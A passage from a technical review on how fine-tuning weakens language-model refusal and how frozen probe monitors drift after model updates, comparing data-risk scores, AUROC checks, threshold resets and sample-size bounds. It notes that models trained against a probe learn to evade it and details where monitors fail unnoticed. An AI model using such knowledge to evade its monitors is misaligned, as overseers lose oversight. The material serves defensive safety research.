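where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Refusal becomes less likely when the two gradients point in opposing directions. But the gradients change as training continues, and Springer and colleagues' theory allows training to start in a harmless direction and then curve towards a harmful one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights moved quickly in a direction associated with harmful training, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score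 dropped below 1.

### Similarity to the alignment data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether refusal is more fragile when the safety training data resemble the fine-tuning data. To control the safety data, the researchers trained their own chat models from pretrained ones, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts with safe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

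To measure similarity, they gave each prompt and reply to a chat model without safety training and recorded the final-layer hidden state of the reply's last token. They scored each safety example by its average cosine similarity to the examples in a fine-tuning task. They then trained separate models on the highest-scoring safety examples, the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection, with 1,000 or 5,000 examples per model. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on the task.

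The table shows the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, and with the full set for comparison. The list-style examples come from Alpaca, and SAMSum is a collection of dialogue summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | High similarity | Random | Low similarity | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 100 list-style examples | 70.3% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
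| 100 harmful examples | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 73.3% |
| Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues emphasise the gap of 10.3 percentage points on SAMSum. With about 300 test prompts, the standard error of such a gap is three to four points, so many of the smaller gaps could be chance. It is more persuasive that, across five models, the low-similarity version gave fewer harmful replies in 35 of 36 comparisons without an added defence. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, after training on harmful data. Low similarity also helped in all 16 comparisons where the researchers added one of two defences that mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

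It is less clear that similarity speeds up the loss of refusal. In the table, the high-similarity models were already 6.3 points worse before fine-tuning, and the gap averaged 5.5 points afterwards. Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples gives better evidence, since its gap grew from 2 points before fine-tuning to an average of 13 afterwards.

The amount of safety data often mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, Llama-2-13B gave harmful replies 53.3% of the time if it had been safety-trained on all the safety data, compared with 70.0% if it had been trained on only the low-similarity selection. A developer who discarded similar examples to make refusal more durable could therefore make it less durable. Hsiung and colleagues also suggest that companies choose, from several safety-trained models, the one whose safety data least resemble a customer's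 data, which requires access to the safety data.

### Why a small distance can be bad

In domain adaptation, a small distance between two datasets usually suggests that a classifier trained on one will work on the other. Here, similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data is associated with worse safety. These findings are compatible because the theory applies to one fixed classifier on two datasets, whereas fine-tuning changes the classifier. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer its training prompts, and this behaviour is more likely to transfer to harmful prompts that resemble them. In Chen and colleagues' bound, similarity is favourable because the second dataset consists of safety examples, so the behaviour that transfers is refusal.

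Result 1 can make this precise, in a derivation original to this reference. If we replace the benign prompts with the fine-tuning prompts, it becomes

harmful refusal ≤ refusal on fine-tuning prompts + half-divergence between the two.

If the fine-tuned model refuses 1% of its training prompts and the half-divergence is 0.3, the model can refuse at most 31% of harmful prompts. A small divergence therefore guarantees a loss of refusal, but nobody can measure it before training because it is the divergence inside the fine-tuned model.

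The distance inside the original model is available, but it varies little between ordinary datasets. Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of the prompts in an ordinary dataset. For any class H that contains the readout, the half-divergence between the harmful prompts and the dataset is at least 0.93. It cannot exceed 1, so every dataset with that refusal rate falls between 0.93 and 1, whether or not training on it would damage refusal. The distance could still flag a dataset of openly harmful prompts.

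Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it isn't an H-divergence. Averaging a safety example's cosine similarity to every example in a task is equivalent to comparing the safety example with one average direction for that task, so a varied dataset can have a low average similarity even to an exact copy of itself.

### Scoring individual examples

Other methods score each fine-tuning example so that a developer can remove the riskiest. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and count refusals to find the layer whose weights most affect refusal. They then average the hidden states at that layer, once for harmful prompts with harmful replies and once for the same prompts with refusals. An example's score is its cosine similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second.

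Zhang and colleagues' method, DataShield, scores each training example using the compliance direction, which points from refusals to harmful replies and comes from their probing study. The score is how much further the training reply lies along this direction than the model's own reply would. They estimate the position of the model's own reply from the prompt's last token, so they don't have to generate a reply for every example.

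Zhang and colleagues compared both methods by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 examples at a time. The table shows attack success on the HarmBench benchmark, meaning the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Random | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Highest LARF scores | 30.0% | 77.0% |
| Highest DataShield scores | 32.0% | 85.0% |
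| Lowest LARF scores | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Lowest DataShield scores | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Both methods identify examples with very different effects. The random baseline is less reliable, since Li and colleagues report a 51% attack success rate for 1,000 random Dolly examples on the same model and benchmark. Differences in training settings could explain the different result. If so, a score computed from the data is not enough by itself to predict the attack success rate.

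Filtering a dataset to preserve refusal is harder than picking out its most and least risky examples. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on Alpaca, this reduced the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, from 61.8% to 32.5%. A competing method that removed the same number of examples only reduced the rate to 58.3%, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement. But for Llama 3 fine-tuned on Dolly, filtering only reduced the rate from 79.0% to 60.0%, compared with 12.8% before fine-tuning. Much of the risk must have come from the 80% of examples that remained.

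The benefit was smaller when Li and colleagues applied LARF to more specialised datasets in programming, medicine and mathematics. Compared with removing examples at random, LARF reduced attack success on DirectHarm4 by an average of 2.7 points across nine combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tests whether such scores work across a whole dataset. The researchers ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group. LARF's ranking did not order the five groups correctly in any of six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, attack success was 84% with LARF's top group and 1% with its bottom group, but the fourth group did more damage than the third. For Llama-2-7B-Chat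 trained on Dolly, the middle group did the most damage.

The paper proposes an alternative, SQSD, which scores each example by the weight change it would cause in one training step. The score is higher when this change points towards weights from harmful training and away from weights from safety training. SQSD ordered the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the damage to larger Qwen models and to Llama-3.1. However, a reward model that rated the safety of each example separated the top and bottom groups nearly as well, with an average gap of 44 points compared with 50 for SQSD.

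It is still unclear what makes some examples risky. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scored highest for Llama-3.1, 872 had point-by-point replies, compared with 276 in a typical thousand. Replies in the top 1,000 were also about two and a half times as long as average. Zhang and colleagues also found long replies among their high-risk Dolly examples, along with more brainstorming and open questions, while classification tasks were mostly low-risk. Yet when Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a Dolly cluster that included classification tasks with list-style answers, 68.7% of the model's replies were harmful. The format of the reply may matter more than the type of task.

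### Training against existing refusals

A benign prompt can also be risky to train on because the original model tends to refuse it. Training the model to answer that prompt works against refusal, much as training on harmful answers does. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues measured this tendency by refusal loss, which is low when the original model assigns a high probability to a fixed refusal sentence as its reply.

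One study built four datasets from the same 100 Alpaca examples, keeping the harmless answers the same but wording the prompts differently. It then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each dataset and rated each resulting model's replies to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5.

| Average refusal loss | Training prompts refused before fine-tuning | Harm score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
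| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The answers, dataset size and training budget were fixed, so this is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between unrelated datasets. But the evidence comes from only one training run per dataset, and the prompts were artificial.

In another experiment, the original model's refusal rate on the training prompts did not by itself predict attack success after fine-tuning. Across nine datasets that artificially triggered refusals, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.10. The original model refused 94% of the prompts in one dataset and 91% in another, but attack success after training was 5% for the first and 69% for the second. Wang and colleagues argue that the first dataset contained a superficial cue, so the model could learn a narrow exception without becoming less likely to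 refuse in general.

They also considered whether a linear rule could tell the altered training prompts from the originals in the model's hidden states, a test close to the proxy A-distance. This did not help predict the damage, because the two kinds of prompt were almost perfectly separable in every condition, including those where training did little damage. The distance showed that the prompts had changed, but not whether the model would learn a narrow exception or a general habit of compliance.

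### Low-risk data with full fine-tuning

If a few examples caused most of the damage, training only on the safest examples should preserve refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety according to two gradient-based methods. The first compares an example's gradient with those of harmful examples, and the second identifies unusual examples. They used these examples to fully fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. The table gives attack success after fine-tuning.

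| Original model | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Before fine-tuning, attack success was 6.2% for the standard model and zero for the other two. Choosing low-conflict data usually reduced the damage, so the scores contain some information, but attack success after fine-tuning was still above 52% in every case. Guo and colleagues did not test LARF or DataShield, whose lowest-scoring examples might have caused less damage.

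The training method mattered far more than the choice of examples, since 100 random Alpaca examples did not raise attack success on the standard model when the researchers used LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA, so their near-zero results for low-scoring examples might not hold for full fine-tuning. A distance computed only from the data and the original model cannot reflect the difference between training methods, because the data and the original model are the same with either method.

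Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to fragile connections between the model's recognition of harm and its output. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the sensitivity of the probability of refusal to changes in one of the last layer's weight matrices had risen 11.2-fold, while the equivalent measure for science questions had risen only 1.2-fold. Copying the original model's final-layer hidden state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal at the first token of the reply. Almost nothing happens between the final layer and the output, so copying this state was nearly certain to restore the preference and doesn't show that the final layer caused the damage.

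Restoring refusal required very little data. After training on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples reduced attack success to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Adding those 50 to the 5,000 would change the dataset by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. So a tiny change in the data can accompany a complete change in refusal, although the order of training may also matter.

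### Comparing the predictors

Most of the successful methods measure movement or position along a direction chosen for its connection with refusal. LARF is one of them, because the difference between its two cosine similarities is the position of a rescaled hidden state along one fixed direction. The scores predicted damage less well when Li and colleagues used only similarity to harmful examples, without subtracting similarity to refusals. Refusal loss measures the original model's behaviour directly, and none of these quantities is a distance between two distributions.

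*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) also found that a general distance measure was a poor predictor of attack success. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets and tested three jailbreak methods. The cosine similarity between prompts and their replies had a correlation of only 0.04 with attack success, compared with 0.71 for reply length and 0.70 for reply toxicity. The reported p-value for reply length, 0.0009, is consistent with counting 18 data points, one for each dataset and attack. With the six datasets as the independent units, it would be about 0.11. Two of the six were openly harmful, which may account for most of the pattern. The study measured distances within each dataset, so it did not test the distance from fine-tuning data to harmful prompts.

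| Predictor | Input | Quantity | Outcome predicted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to alignment data | Both datasets and a model without safety training | Average cosine similarity | Share of harmful replies | Consistent direction across five models, but often small gaps |
| LARF | Fine-tuning data, original model, sample refusals and harmful replies | Position between refusals and harmful replies | Attack success | Good at the extremes on newer models, unreliable in between |
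| DataShield | Same as LARF | Shift along the compliance direction | Attack success | Good at the extremes on three models, but filtering leaves much of the risk |
| Refusal loss | Fine-tuning prompts and original model | Likelihood of a fixed refusal | Average harm score | Controlled test, but only four datasets and one run each |
| SQSD | Fine-tuning data and extra models trained to be harmful or safe | Direction of the weight change from one step | Attack success | Correct order in 10 of 12 tests, at the cost of extra training |
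| Gradient conflict | Fine-tuning data, original model and, for one method, harmful examples | Similarity to harmful gradients, or unusual gradients | Attack success | Some effect, but selected data still did severe damage |
| Prompt–reply similarity | Fine-tuning data | Cosine similarity within each pair | Attack success | No clear relationship in six datasets |

These studies mostly test whether a score can rank examples or datasets, and none of them converts its score into a refusal rate for a new dataset. A developer could try to learn that conversion by keeping the training method constant, fine-tuning on many datasets and recording the refusal rate each time. The developer would then need to test the predictor on datasets from new sources, and would probably have to recalibrate it after changing the learning rate or the number of steps, or after switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

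## How monitors trained before fine-tuning perform afterwards

After fine-tuning, a developer can examine the model itself instead of predicting drift from the data. One easy way is to keep using a monitor trained before fine-tuning, such as a frozen probe that flags harmful prompts. The probe stays the same, but the hidden states it reads now come from a different model.

In domain adaptation terms, the source is the original model's hidden states, for which the developer has labels, and the target is the updated model's hidden states. An update doesn't change which prompts are harmful, so each prompt keeps its correct label. Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits the probe's error after the update to the sum of its error before the update, half the HΔH-divergence between the two sets of hidden states, and the joint error term, λ.

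The theory applies more directly to a frozen probe than to refusal. The limit on lost refusal needed a readout term because fine-tuning usually changes the readout, but a frozen probe doesn't change, so its limits need no such term. For any class H that contains the probe, the share of harmful prompts the probe flags can fall by at most the harmful drift, and its false-alarm rate, the share of benign prompts it flags, can rise by at most the benign drift. This is Result 3 with the probe in place of the readout, and it is also original to this reference.

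A monitor that flags harmful prompts does not show whether the model will refuse them. Lee and colleagues' frozen probes often still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones in models that had almost stopped refusing. A monitor can also fail on a model that refuses as reliably as it did before fine-tuning.

### Rankings after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes as monitors on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. One monitor detects harmful prompts, another personal information, and a third high-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Despite its name, it was trained on labels for the prompts, not on the model's refusals.

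Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, refusals and the removal of private information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe.

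| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely changed the probes' performance, but fine-tuning often reduced it. Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figures are averages over three kinds of training data. The harmfulness monitor's performance fell most after safety training, so the difference in data may explain part of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA.

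The number of cells also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Merging an adapter leaves its behavior nearly unchanged, so the main fine-tuning results come from eight separately trained adapters, four for each model. Duan did train the safety adapter with three random seeds and found similar damage each time.

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for the personal-information monitor, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. These rates include quantization, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. The harmfulness rate for fine-tuning alone must therefore be between 50% and 54%.

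The refusal-compliance monitor may not be as stable in other settings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on the same prompt set, XSTest, and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Their standard probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, compared with a median loss of half a point across all of Duan's updates.

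Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that uses the angles between a prompt's hidden states and those of a fixed set of anchor prompts, rather than using the hidden states' coordinates directly. It lost at most 4.2 points when it combined six layers. Versions that used a single layer lost between 4 and 13 points, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

Duan tried to predict which monitors would fail from information available before the update, such as the monitor's task, the layer and the geometry of the original hidden states. On held-out kinds of update, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual change in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. On a held-out model, the gap was smaller, at 0.67 against 0.64. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which monitors to test first, but it doesn't estimate the loss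 of refusal.

### Drift rather than erasure

A probe trained before fine-tuning and then frozen can fail afterwards because the model's hidden states for harmful and benign prompts have merged or because they have drifted. If they had merged, a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would also fail. In 42 cells that Duan tested, a new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost, so the hidden states had drifted, but harmful and benign prompts were still mostly distinguishable.

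In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues reach a similar view using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into more interpretable features. They propose that these features remain relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns.

λ is small only if a single rule works on both the original and the updated model, so a new probe that works on the updated model does not show that λ is small. A developer could get an upper estimate of λ by training one probe on labelled hidden states from both models, but those labels would also be enough to test the frozen probe directly.

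### Realignment without labels

If an update has only moved the hidden states, it may be possible to move them back. Duan ran the same prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map *A* that turns each new hidden state *h* into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe is then applied to *Ah* instead of *h*. Fitting the map requires both models but no harmfulness labels.

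An example from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues shows that making two distributions match can send inputs with opposite labels to the same point. Unlike ordinary domain adaptation, realignment guards against this by pairing each prompt in one model with the same prompt in the other, so both have the same label. When Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting the map, the probe performed much worse than it did without a map.

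Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better. For the harmfulness monitor, AUROC was 0.951 before the update and 0.954 to 0.958 after the best label-free repair.

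All these results concern rankings, and a repair that restores the ranking may still leave the threshold in the wrong place.

### The same ranking, fifteen times the false alarms

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear harmfulness probes on hidden states averaged over the prompt's tokens and chose a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then kept the probes and threshold fixed while replacing the model with a later public version. Their main set has 18 cases from 16 such updates. In the table, "base" means a pretrained model, and the third column gives the average ratio of the false-alarm rate after the update to the rate before it.

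| Update | Test prompts | False-alarm ratio | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
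| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, shown in the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases. None of them would have met Duan's criteria for an alarm, which are a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70.

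The last row is the only one of the 18 in which the monitor became much more permissive. It missed 26% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% afterwards, even though it ranked prompts almost as well as before. A developer who checked only AUROC could not have told this case apart from the first row, where the monitor became far too sensitive.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases in the first half of the study. In the second half, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Most updates in the first half turned a base model into a chat model, while most in the second half started from a model that already had chat training. The second kind is closer to what a company does when it fine-tunes a finished chat model. The two halves also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the results don't establish that monitors for chat models are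 more stable.

In a more controlled test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA on different datasets. After 25 steps, the probe's false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Longer training did not make the damage worse, but they trained only once on each dataset.

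In Shire and Kim's experiment, training on safety data damaged monitors more than training on ordinary instructions did. Duan's harmfulness monitor also degraded most after safety training. Neither study measured refusal, but safety data should strengthen it, whereas training on Alpaca sometimes weakens it. A badly degraded monitor may therefore mean that the model has become more cautious, which makes monitor failure hard to use as a sign of lost refusal.

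### Mean and spread

Shire and Kim explain the change in false alarms with a model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model predicts that a prompt's score will change from *s* to

μ₁ + (*s* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The predicted false-alarm rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold.

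Small changes matter. Suppose, for example, that benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Change in benign scores | False-alarm rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by 0.6 | 4.2% |
| Standard deviation grows by 30% | 3.7% |
| Both | 9.2% |

If the scores of harmful prompts change by the same formula, every pair of prompts keeps its order and AUROC does not change, as in the earlier Gaussian example where every score fell by 3.

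Shire and Kim registered predictions for this model before scoring the second half of their updates. Its predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, but many of those rates were easy to predict because they had barely moved. Among the 22 that had moved, the model was within a factor of 1.5 for 17, compared with 9 for a version that used only the mean, so the change in spread is important. Because the model uses scores from after the update, it can explain the damage but not forecast it.

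### Which check notices the damage?

A developer can turn the same idea into a practical test by keeping the benign prompts that set the threshold, running them through the updated model, and calculating the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. The developer then estimates the false-alarm rate from these two numbers, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The test raises an alert if the estimated rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

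Shire and Kim compared this check with several others in 156 combinations of update and layer from the first half of the study. They counted a monitor as damaged if its actual false-alarm rate on separate prompts had doubled or halved.

| Check | Share of damaged monitors flagged | Share of undamaged monitors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
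| Direct count of false alarms on the stored prompts | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage because it does not depend on the threshold. The direct count did about as well as the estimate. The direct count made some mistakes because a 1% false alarm rate on 1,000 stored prompts gives only about ten false alarms, so chance has a large effect on the count.

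The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the most relevant to domain adaptation because it uses a distance from the theory. It compares the probe's scores on benign prompts before and after the update, and finds the cutoff where the share of prompts scoring above it changes most. That change is half the H-divergence for the class of thresholds on the probe's score, so it is the benign drift for that class. These threshold rules are well suited to the monitor. The test caught almost all of the damage but also raised an alarm for 46% of undamaged monitors.

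One reason for the unnecessary alarms is that the largest difference can occur far from the threshold. Suppose normally distributed benign scores all rise by 0.16 standard deviations. The largest difference is then 6.4 percentage points, near the middle of the distribution. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, this is just enough to be significant at the 5% level in a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But the false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%, which would not count as damage.

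The theoretical guarantee is also weak at such a low false-alarm rate. With a benign drift of 6.4 percentage points, it guarantees only that the new rate is at most 7.4%, more than seven times the target. To guarantee a rate below 2%, a developer would have to show that the drift is less than one percentage point, which takes more than 1,000 prompts. Measuring the rate at the one threshold that matters is much easier than bounding the change at every possible threshold.

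Other general measures of change also predicted monitor performance poorly. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity measure CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-alarm ratio at the monitor's layer was 3.2.

The angle between the old and new harmfulness directions has the opposite problem, since it can be large even when the probe still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied probes from four base models to eight models derived from them. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the direction the probe reads.

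Simulated drift can be far more destructive. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues perturbed a safety classifier's input representations by the equivalent of a rotation of about one degree. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The two studies measure angles differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but simulated drift is clearly no substitute for testing a real update.

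### Resetting the threshold

A developer who finds that the false-alarm rate has changed can run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this in the nine cases from the first half of their study. The average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels or retraining.

Resetting the threshold does not always restore detection. In the worst case, the Mistral monitor flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it flagged 79%, but it also raised far too many false alarms, and with the new threshold it flagged 35%. In most other cases, detection after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

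Realignment was less reliable at keeping the false-alarm rate on target. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 cases, nine from each half of their study and nine from their own fine-tuned models. AUROC stayed high throughout, but the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a map that allows only rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a monitor therefore still has to check its threshold.

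The stored prompts must also resemble those the monitor will receive. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same model they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public test set. These checks and repairs are also unreliable against deliberate manipulation, since *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a frozen probe quickly learn to evade it while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

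Checks and repairs that use only benign prompts also cannot detect or fix the kind of merging that could explain lost refusal. Suppose a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate and, as in the earlier example of merging, fine-tuning lowers the mean harmful score from 4 to 0.5 but leaves benign scores unchanged. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, so the estimated rate, the direct count and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on benign scores all show no change, and resetting the threshold leaves it where it was. But the monitor now flags 3% of harmful prompts instead of 95%. AUROC would show the problem, since it falls from 0.998 to 0.638, but computing it requires labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones, so a developer needs both to detect both kinds of failure.

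## What a divergence-based monitor could establish

A provider that keeps the original model, the fine-tuned model and a fixed set of labelled prompts could combine these measurements in one monitor. The procedure below, its interpretation and the sample sizes are new in this report, but the individual measurements and inequalities come from published work.

### The monitoring procedure

Before fine-tuning, the provider chooses a layer, trains a linear probe on prompts outside the fixed set and gives the probe a threshold. The remaining steps follow fine-tuning:

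1. Run the fixed prompts through both models and save the last token's hidden state at the chosen layer.
2. Measure separation in the fine-tuned model. Train a new probe on half of the prompts, then calculate how much more often it flags harmful prompts than benign ones in the other half.
3. Measure harmful drift and benign drift separately. Score both models' hidden states with the original probe, and find the cutoff where the share of prompts scoring above it changes most.
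4. Apply the original probe at its original threshold and count the harmful and benign prompts it flags.
5. Sample replies from both models and count the refusals of each kind of prompt.

Apart from sampling error, the results support these conclusions:

| Measurement | What a pass proves | What a fail proves |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Some linear rule still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so Result 1 allows selective refusal | Little, because another rule might do better |
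| Drift | Separation along the probe's direction has survived (Result 2). Refusal has too, if the readout is an unchanged threshold on the same score (Result 3) | The hidden states have moved along that direction, with an unknown effect on refusal |
| Frozen threshold | Separation is at least the gap between the two flagged shares | Drift is at least as large as the change in either flagged share |
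| Sampled refusals | The model still refuses selectively on prompts like these | Selective refusal has weakened, for an unknown reason |

A model that has stopped refusing can pass every test except the last. In the running example, raising only the readout's threshold from 2 to 5 cuts refusal of harmful prompts to 16%, but the frozen probe still flags 98% of them. Lee and colleagues' partly frozen Llama model would also have passed these tests at any of its frozen layers.

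A provider can learn more about the hidden states from sampled refusals than it can learn about refusal from the hidden states. For any class that contains the readout, separation is at least the refusal gap, and harmful drift plus the readout term is at least the fall in harmful refusal. The provider can get both lower bounds from sampled refusals, without inspecting any hidden states.

The hidden states are more useful for diagnosis, because high separation in a model that has stopped refusing suggests that repairing the readout may be enough to restore refusal.

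### How many prompts the monitor needs

To use Results 2 and 3, the provider needs an upper limit on drift for harmful prompts in general, not just for those in the sample. Redko and colleagues give the standard lemma for the HΔH-divergence. For two independent samples of *m* inputs each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true divergence ≤ measured divergence + 4√((2*V* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*).

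*V* is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For linear rules, *V* is one more than the number of coordinates, so it is 4,097 for the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary H-divergence has the same limit with *V* in place of 2*V*.

Suppose the provider wants an error of at most 0.2 in the divergence, which corresponds to 10 percentage points of refusal, with 95% confidence. Solving for *m* gives about 29 million prompts per sample for the H-divergence and 61 million for the HΔH-divergence. If a sharper proof halved the factor of 4, the H-divergence would still require about 7 million prompts per sample.

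The lemma gives a sufficient number of prompts, but training a useful probe takes far fewer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes of a language model's uncertainty often performed satisfactorily after 128 to 256 training examples. But setting an upper limit on drift requires showing that no linear rule does better than the trained one, and small samples cannot show this. Some linear rule can divide almost any 4,097 hidden states into any two groups, so two samples of 2,000 prompts each would have a measured divergence of 2 even if they came from the same distribution.

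Fixing one direction in advance makes the problem much easier. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in the measured distribution of a single score:

Pr[largest error > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2*m*ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, *m* is ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740. Drift compares two distributions, so their errors can total 0.10 in the half-divergence, or 0.20 in the divergence. Keeping both errors within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 877 prompts per sample. The two models can receive the same prompts, because this argument doesn't require the samples to be independent of each other.

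| Rules the provider wants to cover | Prompts per sample |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on one fixed score | 877 |
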